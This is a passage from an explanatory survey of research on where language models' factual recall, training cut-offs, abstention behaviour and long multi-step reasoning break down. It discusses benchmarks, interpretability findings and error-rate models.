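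They put each question to the model eight times. If *c* answers were correct and *i* were incorrect, the score for question *q* is

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

A fact counts as stored if this score is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage tests. It counts as known only if the score is above 0.5 on all four open recall questions. The models took the storage tests without reasoning, so that they couldn't work out an answer from other facts. They answered the recall questions both with and without reasoning.

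Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 stored between 95% and 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between about a quarter and a third. To measure the effect of rarity, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were as follows, with recall given as a percentage of stored facts:

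| | Least-viewed fifth | Most-viewed fifth | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
| Recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of facts that the model both stored and recalled without reasoning, which is about 60% for rare facts and 84% for popular ones. If the model had stored rare facts as often as popular ones, and its recall rate for rare facts had stayed the same, the 60% would have risen to 63%. The difference in storage therefore accounts for only about 3 points of the 24-point gap.

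Part of the difference between storage and recall comes from the definitions. Passing one of two tests is easier than passing all four, and the storage tests supply about 100 words of context that might help a model guess. The comparison between rare and popular facts is more reliable because the same tests were used for both. Results from models trained to reason also suggest that the storage tests distinguish stored facts from missing ones. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts these models had stored but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of those they had failed to store.

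In most of the models trained to reason, reasoning made correct answers more consistent. This suggests that it did more than vary the eight answers so that one was more likely to be right. The researchers think that it mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored, since none of the questions requires several steps of deduction. Smaller Gemma 3 models, which Google did not train to reason in this way, became less consistent when prompted to work step by step.

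These results suggest that there is no single point where a model's knowledge ends. Gemini 3 Pro has stored nearly every fact in the benchmark, but failures of recall are still common. Reversing a question often affected recall, while rephrasing it made no significant difference. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the questions ran in the same direction as the Wikipedia text, and 74% when they ran the other way. Reasoning reduced this gap from about 9 percentage points to 2. On multiple-choice questions the reverse direction was no harder, so the models could often recognise an answer that they had failed to produce.

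The results also limit what the training experiments can explain. Gu and colleagues tested their models by having them complete sentences like those in the training data, which is close to testing whether the models had stored the facts. If the strongest models store almost all the facts on ordinary Wikipedia pages, a storage threshold can't be the main reason for their errors on those subjects. It may well be the main reason in smaller models, since Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

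Calderon and colleagues report recall only for the two ends of the popularity range, so it remains unknown whether recall falls abruptly or gradually. The benchmark also covers only facts on Wikipedia, so it contains few very obscure ones.

### The training cut-off as a second edge

A model's training data ends at some date, the *training cut-off*. Accuracy should show a cliff there, because the number of documents about later events drops to zero. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) looked for this cliff with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. They chose events that nobody could reliably have predicted. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for its agreement with the correct one, and an algorithm searched for *change points*, dates at which the average score shifts.

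xAI's Grok 4 showed the clearest drop. Its average score was 1.67 for events up to mid-November 2024, where the algorithm placed one change point. It placed another at the start of January 2025, after which the model declined to answer 77% of the questions. Most of the fall therefore happened within about six weeks of a record that spans almost five years. But only about 45 questions cover those weeks, and the algorithm is designed to detect sudden shifts, so it would also split a gradual decline into steps.

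Other models appear to have more than one edge. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 between then and December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such steps may correspond to different phases of training. But at least eleven of the models, from nine developers, have a change point on 19 or 26 February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same week. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in web data that the companies all use, seems a better explanation for the earlier step.

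The scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer, because a refusal earns no points. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions in the middle period, and it might have answered some of them correctly. After the last change point, refusal rates ranged from 13% for the smallest Gemma 3 model tested to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two models can therefore have similar scores after the cut-off even if one mostly declines to answer and the other mostly makes up answers.

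Neither the developer nor the model is a fully reliable source for a model's cut-off date. OpenAI gives July 2024 as the cut-off for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. When researchers asked the model for its cut-off, its answer was September 2021. Grok 4's answer was about a year too early.

The cut-off can also affect questions that don't mention a date or a recent event. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The European Union had made that level its legal limit in February 2024, after the model's training data ended. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and gave no sign that its information might be out of date.

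## How a model switches between answering and declining

When a model lacks a fact, it can either make up an answer or say that it doesn't know. Refusal rates on questions about events after models' training cut-offs showed that models differ widely in which they do. This behaviour depends on internal signals that vary gradually, such as how familiar a name is, but the reply is usually either an answer or a refusal.

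Part of this abruptness comes from the way software picks tokens. Let *g* be the amount by which the model's score for beginning an answer exceeds its score for beginning a refusal. If these are the only two possible replies, the probability of declining is

$$P(\text{decline}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(g/\tau)}$$

where *τ* is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the software adds. At *τ* = 1, the probability falls from 90% to 10% as *g* rises from −2.2 to 2.2. At *τ* = 0.1, the same fall takes a tenth of that distance. Many systems always pick the token with the highest probability, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. The reply then flips as soon as *g* changes sign, however slowly *g* was changing.

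### Features that respond to familiar names

In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team described a mechanism of this kind in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team traced how the model's outputs arise from *features*, patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable concept. They found that features promoting a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress the refusal. The model can therefore answer when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but it declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers during the question about Batkin, the model fairly consistently replied that he plays chess.

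The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous one that he did not write. They attribute this to his name being familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not name any of his papers.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. To find features that separated the two groups, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to known names, such as "Michael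 Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened them while the chat version of the model responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, raised the refusal rate to almost 100%. As a control, the researchers strengthened random features by the same amount. Preventing the model from representing the unknown-name feature greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had found the features in the base model, before chat training, which suggests that chat training made use of an existing signal.

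However, strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effect would likely have been larger if declining were the default in Gemma and familiarity suppressed it, as in Claude. Refusals in Gemma seem to depend more on an active signal that a name is unfamiliar. The interventions were also very strong, around twice the normal size of the model's internal activity at that point, so they are better evidence of what the features can do than of what they usually do.

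The unknown-name feature also affects recall. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened it, the later parts of the model that normally extract facts about a name attended to the name less, even when the model had stored facts about it. When a name is only weakly familiar, a model may therefore be both more likely to decline and less able to retrieve those facts.

These experiments don't show how sharply the familiarity signal changes between known and unknown names. The researchers discarded borderline names. Their autoencoder also sets any activity below a learned threshold to zero, so a feature can appear to switch on abruptly even if the underlying signal changes gradually.

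Refusals also depend on signals other than familiarity. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small follow-up in which a researcher told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model said it didn't know, but without this instruction it correctly answered 3√3. Features for role-playing as a child had strengthened the features for "I don't know". A feature for difficult problems also contributed, although it was active too when the model played a graduate student and answered the question. This feature was inactive when the model, as a preschooler, correctly gave the square root of 25, but strengthening it made a refusal more likely. These results are consistent with a mechanism that combines several signals, none of them sufficient alone. Anthropic calls the result preliminary, and it comes from a close study of one prompt.

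### Confidence as a cause of declining

A model can be familiar with a name but lack the fact asked for, so its confidence in the specific answer would be a better basis for declining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use this confidence, with a four-phase experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Alibaba's Qwen 80B.

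In the first phase, the models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to decline. The researchers took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The raw probabilities were too high, so the researchers divided each model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, using 1,000 other questions to set the constant. DeepSeek's model was so overconfident that its constant was 29.3, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4o. The researchers also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

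The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining. The prompt encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o now declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% on the full set. The researchers then modelled the probability of declining with a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{decline}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

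*C* is the model's confidence from the first phase, and *D* is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right. In GPT-4o, the effect of *C* was about ten times as large as that of *D*, that of the question's wording or that of the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia.

Gemma was equally likely to answer or decline a question of average difficulty when its confidence was 38.4% (38.6% in one of the figures). The curve's scale, 1/|*β<sub>C</sub>*|, was 18 percentage points, which makes the edge soft, with a transition about 79 points wide on a 100-point scale. With four options, confidence in the chosen one should be at least 25%, and at that level the fitted curve gives a 68% chance of declining, compared with 3% at full confidence. DeepSeek's curve was equally soft, but its midpoint was 74.2%, and the model declined 82% of the questions, compared with 27% for Gemma.

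The switch may still be sharp for individual questions. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so a 50% refusal rate at a given confidence level means that it declined about half of the questions at that level, not that it had a 50% chance of declining each one. If measured confidence only roughly tracks the signal that Gemma uses, a sharp threshold on that signal would look gradual in the average across questions.

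Some evidence suggests that the confidence measure is rough. In all four models, Kumaran and colleagues found that the confidence stated in words helped to predict refusals even after they accounted for probability-based confidence. Yet stated confidence was worse than probability-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma, the researchers could estimate both measures from the model's internal activity just before it answered, and neither measure added much information to that activity. They also found no sign that Gemma used any other knowledge of whether its answer was correct. If it uses none, it will decline the wrong questions whenever its confidence is wrong.

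The third phase tested cause and effect by changing Gemma's internal activity. The researchers took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 correctly. They subtracted its average activity on the second group from its average activity on the first, then added or subtracted a small multiple of the difference while the model worked on 500 new questions. The refusal rate was about 28% without this change. It rose to 66.5% when they pushed the activity as far as they could towards low confidence and fell to 7% when they pushed it towards high confidence.

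This is better evidence than the earlier experiments on names because the added activity was at most 6% of the normal level, rather than twice that level. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the refusal option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence. But the two groups of questions differed in the probability of declining as well as in confidence. That probability averaged 27% for the weak group and 12% for the strong one, so the added activity may have directly pushed the model towards or away from refusing.

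In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. Higher thresholds led to more refusals, but the models followed the instruction only loosely. When GPT-4o had 80% confidence in an answer, it declined half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%, although it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. The original prompt had little effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers therefore generated 20 rewordings, 13 of which produced refusal rates above 80% at a stated threshold of 100%, and used the one with the highest rate. A user who tells a model to answer only if it is 90% sure can't assume it will apply that threshold.

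### Where the false answers fall

If a model's willingness to answer depends on a different signal from its knowledge, the two can drop at different points. Suppose that familiarity *f* runs from 0 to 1. Let *k*(*f*) be the chance that the model knows the answer, and *a*(*f*) the chance that it gives one:

$$k(f) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\frac{f-0.5}{0.07}\right)}, \qquad a(f) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\frac{f-0.35}{0.05}\right)}$$

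These numbers are invented for illustration. The model's knowledge drops off at a familiarity of 0.5, but the model keeps answering until familiarity falls to around 0.35. Let *a*(*f*) be the chance that the model answers a question at familiarity *f*, and *k*(*f*) the chance that it knows the answer. If the two chances are independent at each level of familiarity, and every answer given without knowledge is wrong, the share of questions that receive a false answer is *a*(*f*)(1 − *k*(*f*)).

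| Familiarity | Knows the answer | Gives an answer | Gives a false answer | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 95% | 48% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 19% | 73% | 59% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 27% | 25% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 5% | 5% | 95% |

False answers are most common just past the edge of the model's knowledge, peaking at 61% at a familiarity of about 0.43. They become rarer as familiarity falls further because the model declines more often. A tester who uses only very famous and completely invented names would therefore miss most of the false answers. The few answers the model gives about obscure subjects are still unreliable, and at a familiarity of 0.3 only 5% are correct.

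Raising the familiarity level at which the model switches from declining to answering lowers the peak but also reduces the number of correct answers. Moving the centre of the answering curve from 0.35 to 0.55 lowers the peak from 61% to 16%, but at a familiarity of 0.6 it also lowers the share of questions answered correctly from 80% to 59%. A model could avoid this trade-off if it could detect which of its answers would be correct, but familiarity alone doesn't provide that information.

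### Why training may encourage guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that ordinary grading rewards models for answering when they should decline. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model has confidence *p* in its best guess, its expected score is *p* for guessing and zero for declining, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines use this kind of grading.

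The paper proposes that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*, so answering is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that the company Artificial Analysis introduced in 2025, deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

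The same formula gives the penalty for wrong answers implied by the point where the invented model in the table switches. At a familiarity of 0.35, the model is equally likely to answer or decline, and its chance of knowing the answer is 10.5%. This would be the right place to switch if the penalty for a wrong answer were only about 0.12 points. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should switch at a familiarity of 0.5, and with a penalty of 9 points, at about 0.65.

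The derivation shows what a model should do to get the highest score, but a particular model may not have learned to do this in training. Models do not always guess too much. In the second phase of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek's model declined 82% of the questions, although it had answered 67.7% of the same questions correctly when it could not decline. The prompt had encouraged caution, so a model's threshold for declining evidently depends on its instructions as well as its training.

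*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on training. The researchers tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which have no definite answer. In one question, a dog is prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the model must say how much to give without being told the dog's weight. Other questions contain false assumptions or concern events after the model's training. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions to which the model gave no definite answer. Another language model judged the responses, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

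The results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set. Increasing the size of Meta's Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. To measure the effect of training for reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on mathematics and science, where such training usually helps. Giving one of them more time to reason increased its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell.

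The researchers also tested saved copies of the Tülu 3 model from successive stages of its training. Abstention mostly improved in the early stages, when the model learned from example replies and human preferences. It got worse in the last stage, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. The grading argument predicts this decline, although the researchers only hypothesize that the reward caused it. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer anyway, so a failure to notice uncertainty does not fully explain the problem. Similarly, among questions that a small Gemma model had answered, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones.

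The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these results may not hold for current ones. Most of the questions are unanswerable for anyone, so the benchmark measures general willingness to decline more than it measures behaviour at the edge of a model's knowledge. A prompt that described when to abstain improved results for both reasoning and ordinary models.

### False answers from limited memory

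Better grading might not remove all false answers. Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that a system with limited memory can do best by treating some false statements as facts. They consider a very large set of plausible statements, of which a small random selection are facts. The system scores each statement between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. The penalty is −ln *x* for giving a fact the score *x*, and −ln(1 − *x*) for giving a falsehood that score.

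One might expect a system that is short of memory to forget some facts, or to give middling scores when unsure. The theorem rules out both. The best system gives every fact the same high score. It gives most false statements a score of zero, but it gives a fraction *q* of them exactly the same high score as the facts. This fraction depends only on *b*, the number of bits of memory available per fact:

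$$b = \log_2 \frac{1}{q}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 2^{-b}$$

Each additional bit of memory per fact halves the fraction of falsehoods that the system accepts, but no finite amount of memory reduces it to zero. With 10 bits per fact, the system accepts one falsehood in 1,024. Suppose it has stored nothing about a person's birthday and checks all 365 possible dates. If the accepted falsehoods are scattered at random, there is a 30% chance that it will accept at least one date with the same confidence as a real fact. A confidence cut-off can't help, because any cut-off that excludes the false date also excludes every fact.

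This result depends on the penalties. Guo and Li also analyse systems that accept or reject each statement, for which forgetting can be useful. By their formula, a system with 5 bits per fact that accepts every fact must also accept one falsehood in 32. If it is allowed to reject half of the facts, it can reduce this to about one in 4,100. A designer who considers false answers much worse than refusals could therefore choose a system that declines more often, but that system would lose facts it could otherwise have recalled.

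The theorem assumes that the facts, like telephone numbers, follow no pattern, so a system can't work out one from another. It also assumes that facts are a vanishingly small share of plausible statements, and that anything the system has not stored counts as false. This last assumption makes the task easier than in real life, where a statement missing from the training data may be true, so the result shows that false answers can arise even without that difficulty.

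To test whether real networks behave this way, Guo and Li trained small ones to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some strings outside the set scored as high as those in it. The scores were more spread out than the theorem predicts, but they carried only about 12% more information than the minimum needed for the same error rates. Guo and Li got similar results when they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters on 10,000 book numbers or invented 13-digit codes, where the excess was 14% to 22%.

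How much this matters for a large model depends on how much memory it uses for such facts, which may be far less than its size suggests. Guo and Li argue that patterns in language and reasoning usually take up capacity that isolated facts would otherwise use, much as web text did in Gu and colleagues' experiments. But the strongest models have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so a shortage of memory is unlikely to explain most false answers about them.

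## Long and deep reasoning

Models can fail to add up a list, move the pieces of a puzzle or follow a chain of inferences once the task gets long or deep enough. This happens even when the prompt contains everything they need, so a lack of stored facts can't explain it. In several studies, accuracy held up to a point and then collapsed. The risk of error at each step probably grows as tasks get longer or deeper, because a small, constant risk would produce a much gentler decline.

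### Constant and growing error rates

Suppose that a task has *n* steps and that one mistake ruins the result. At each step, a model that has made no mistake so far has a chance *h* of making one. For small *h*, the chance of success is close to

$$S(n) = e^{-hn}$$

This curve falls to 90% at a length of 0.105/*h* and to 10% at 2.303/*h*, so the second length is always about 22 times the first. A more reliable model has a curve of the same shape, stretched over greater lengths.

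Now suppose that the error rate grows, so that after *t* steps it is *h*e<sup>*kt*</sup>. Adding up the rates from the start of the task to step *n* gives

$$S(n) = \exp\left(-\int_0^n h e^{kt}\,dt\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{h}{k}\left(e^{kn}-1\right)\right)$$

Actuaries use the same formula, the Gompertz law, for human survival. With *h* = 0.001 and *k* = 0.02, the error rate doubles every 35 steps. Success is about 92% at 50 steps, 73% at 100 and 7% at 200. If the rate stayed at 0.001, success at 200 steps would be 82%.

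However, a growing error rate produces a cliff only if it starts out extremely low compared with how fast it grows. In this example, accuracy falls gradually, from 90% at 57 steps to 10% at 193. That transition width of 136 steps is about as large as the number of steps to the edge, 135. With *h* at one in a million and *k* = 0.1, accuracy is still 99.6% at 60 steps, the edge is at about 111, and the transition width is 31.

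### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known report of a collapse is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which researchers at Apple published in June 2025. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary to test models that write out their reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

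Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Hanoi puzzle almost every time with five discs, which takes 31 moves. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a sceptical commentary in Communications of the ACM, emphasised that it got less than 80% of attempts right with seven discs and almost none with eight. In River Crossing it failed with only three pairs, although the solution takes 11 moves. Versions of the models that don't reason first did as well or better on the easiest puzzles and worse on harder ones, and their accuracy also collapsed on the hardest. Giving the models a method for solving the puzzle made little difference to the difficulty at which they failed.

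Lawsen (2025) replied the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which blamed the experiment. Lawsen, who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet Apple had scored the models as failing these puzzles. The Hanoi answers were also very long. In one replication, a model listed some moves and then wrote that "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, several models nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. Writing the program shows that a model knows the method, which is in many textbooks, but not that it can carry out all 32,767 moves without a mistake.

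The length limit explains less of the collapse than it first seemed to. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the solution for eight discs takes about 2,550 tokens, and Apple had allowed 64,000. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. But in a revised version of their paper, Apple's researchers report that the models made wrong moves long before the end. With eight discs, they typically made their first illegal move around move 40 or 50 of 255.

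The revision also drops the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Apple's researchers note that the failures with three pairs remain. To check whether random sampling of tokens caused the collapse, they reran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero. It solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18% with sampling.

A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the results either. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so at a constant rate it should roughly square the chance of success. A model that solves 80% of seven-disc puzzles should then solve about 64% of eight-disc ones, far more than Claude did. Apple's finding that instructions didn't help is less secure. The instructions for Hanoi were a complete solution method, but those for Checker Jumping, another of the puzzles, were to try legal moves and backtrack from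 dead ends, so the model still had to do most of the solving itself.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the length limit, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four discs on, and in most trials they made legal moves back and forth without end.

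In River Crossing, by contrast, where the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, so a collapse as pairs are added is weak evidence of how long a model can reason.

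Some of the reported failures came from impossible puzzles, but accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi still collapsed when the length limit was removed. It is less clear that this collapse is a failure of reasoning. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models a rule for each move and relabelled the discs at random, so that they couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate.

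*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* tests newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles and still reports a collapse. But according to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro succeeds at Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle that Apple also used. The length of its reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas the models Apple tested began to write less as they neared collapse.

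*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports the longest correct solution, 1,048,575 moves for 20 discs. Its system splits the puzzle into single moves and chooses each one by a vote among several answers. Without voting to correct errors, a model would need an error rate of about one in ten million per move to have a 90% chance of finishing correctly.

### Errors that breed errors

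Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning from the task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its value to a running total. Most models handled the first turn almost perfectly. Yet when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of the tasks by turn 15.

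Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, varying how many were wrong. Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone accounted for some of the decline. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, stayed nearly perfect on a correct history. But in models of every size, accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a history full of errors with more errors.

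Self-conditioning can't by itself cause a collapse when a single mistake counts as failure, because the history contains no mistakes until the task has already failed. The success curve can be steeper than exp(−*hn*) only if the per-step chance of a *first* mistake rises, and in this experiment only the effect of length could raise it. Self-conditioning matters after the first mistake, when it makes the model less likely to get later steps right. It could also matter earlier if a model makes mistakes in its reasoning that don't appear in the final answer.

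The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason. When they reasoned before each answer, they were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. This may be because the training rewards success instead of likely continuations, or because the models no longer saw their reasoning from earlier turns.

Reasoning also allowed models to do many more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up to 2,176 values with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rates were constant, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540. Raising per-step accuracy from 99.8% to 99.99% would therefore be enough for a model to handle tasks 18 times as long.

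### A cliff in repetitive work

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Focused Are LLMs?*, found that whole-task accuracy on even simpler work fell faster than a constant error rate predicts. They gave five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three tasks with a single correct answer. The models had to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet, add two long numbers, and multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics while keeping track of an overall factor. They couldn't run code.

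Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for short sequences and then dropped rapidly to zero, typically at a length between 10 and 100. This is far below the length of text the models can process. To describe the drop, the researchers fitted

$$S(N) = \exp\left(-\beta_0\,\alpha^{N-1} N\right)$$

where *N* is the length of the output, *β*<sub>0</sub> is the basic error rate and *α* measures how fast the rate grows with length. If *α* = 1, the formula reduces to the constant-rate curve. If *α* is larger, it contains an exponential inside an exponential, like the formula derived above with *h* = *β*<sub>0</sub> and *k* = ln *α*.

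The two formulas differ only in the error rate they apply to each step. In the derivation, the rate rises as the model works through the task, so the first 50 steps of a long task are as safe as a 50-step task. Hou and colleagues' formula applies the highest rate to all *N* steps, as if a longer task were riskier from the start, so it predicts a steeper fall in the success rate. With *h* = 0.001 and *k* = 0.02, the predicted success rate is 88% at 50 steps, 48% at 100 and less than 0.01% at 200.

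The researchers scored only whole sequences, so their results don't show where the first mistake occurred. *The Illusion of Thinking* hints that the length of the whole task matters from the start. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, even though it made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs.

Hou and colleagues explain the cliff with a model from the physics of magnets. Each token is either correct or incorrect, like a small magnet that points up or down. The prompt pulls every token towards being correct, while random influences between pairs of tokens interfere. The number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so interference eventually overwhelms the prompt. They propose that this interference comes from attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. They describe mistakes as spreading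 through the sequence. But as with self-conditioning, a mistake that spreads can't lower the chance of a fully correct answer, because the answer is already wrong. The interference would therefore have to come from correct tokens as well.

The theory reproduces the shape of the fitted curve, but the researchers inferred the strength of the interference from the accuracy results instead of measuring it inside a model. They describe the drop as a crossover, a gradual change from one regime to another, which is a more cautious claim than a phase transition. In physics, a phase transition such as freezing is perfectly abrupt only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite system, it happens over a narrow range that shrinks as the system grows. Showing a phase transition in a language model would require evidence of similar sharpening.

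Splitting the task is a better test of whether the error rate grows with length. If the rate were constant, splitting would not change the overall chance of success, because the chances for the parts would multiply to the same figure. Splitting raises the overall chance only if the rate grows with length. With the numbers used in the derivation, four separate tasks of 50 steps would all succeed 71% of the time, compared with 7% for one task of 200. When Hou and colleagues split the symbol multiplication into two or three parts, the cliff appeared at roughly two or three times the length. Gemini 2.5 Pro closely followed the curve predicted from its unsplit results. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than predicted when it also had to combine the overall factor, probably because splitting and merging introduced errors.

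### Logical depth

A problem can also become harder when its parts depend on one another in more complicated ways. In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain given a set of premises. They scored each problem's complexity by adding up weights for its logical operators, from 1 for "and" to 3.5 for "either, but not both". They then added 2 for each inference step and took the square root of the total.

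The paper describes accuracy as stable up to a critical complexity and then collapsing abruptly, as water freezes at a critical temperature. Its full results look more gradual. The researchers divided the problems into nine groups of increasing complexity, and three of the stronger models had the following accuracy (in percent):

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
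| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95 | 86 | 87 | 78 | 72 | 60 | 48 | 47 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | 92 | 90 | 84 | 70 | 50 | 51 | 42 | 41 |
| Qwen3 14B | 100 | 95 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 70 | 46 | 32 | 34 |

Qwen3 14B has the largest drop between neighbouring groups of the 16 models, at 25 points. But by rough interpolation, its transition spans about five of the eight steps between the first and last groups, as does DeepSeek V3.1's. The square root also compresses the high end of the scale, which makes a fall there look steeper than it would on the original count. The published figures show a decline to near the guessing level of 33%, and the phase transition is an analogy, though individual problems may still have sharp thresholds that the averages hide.

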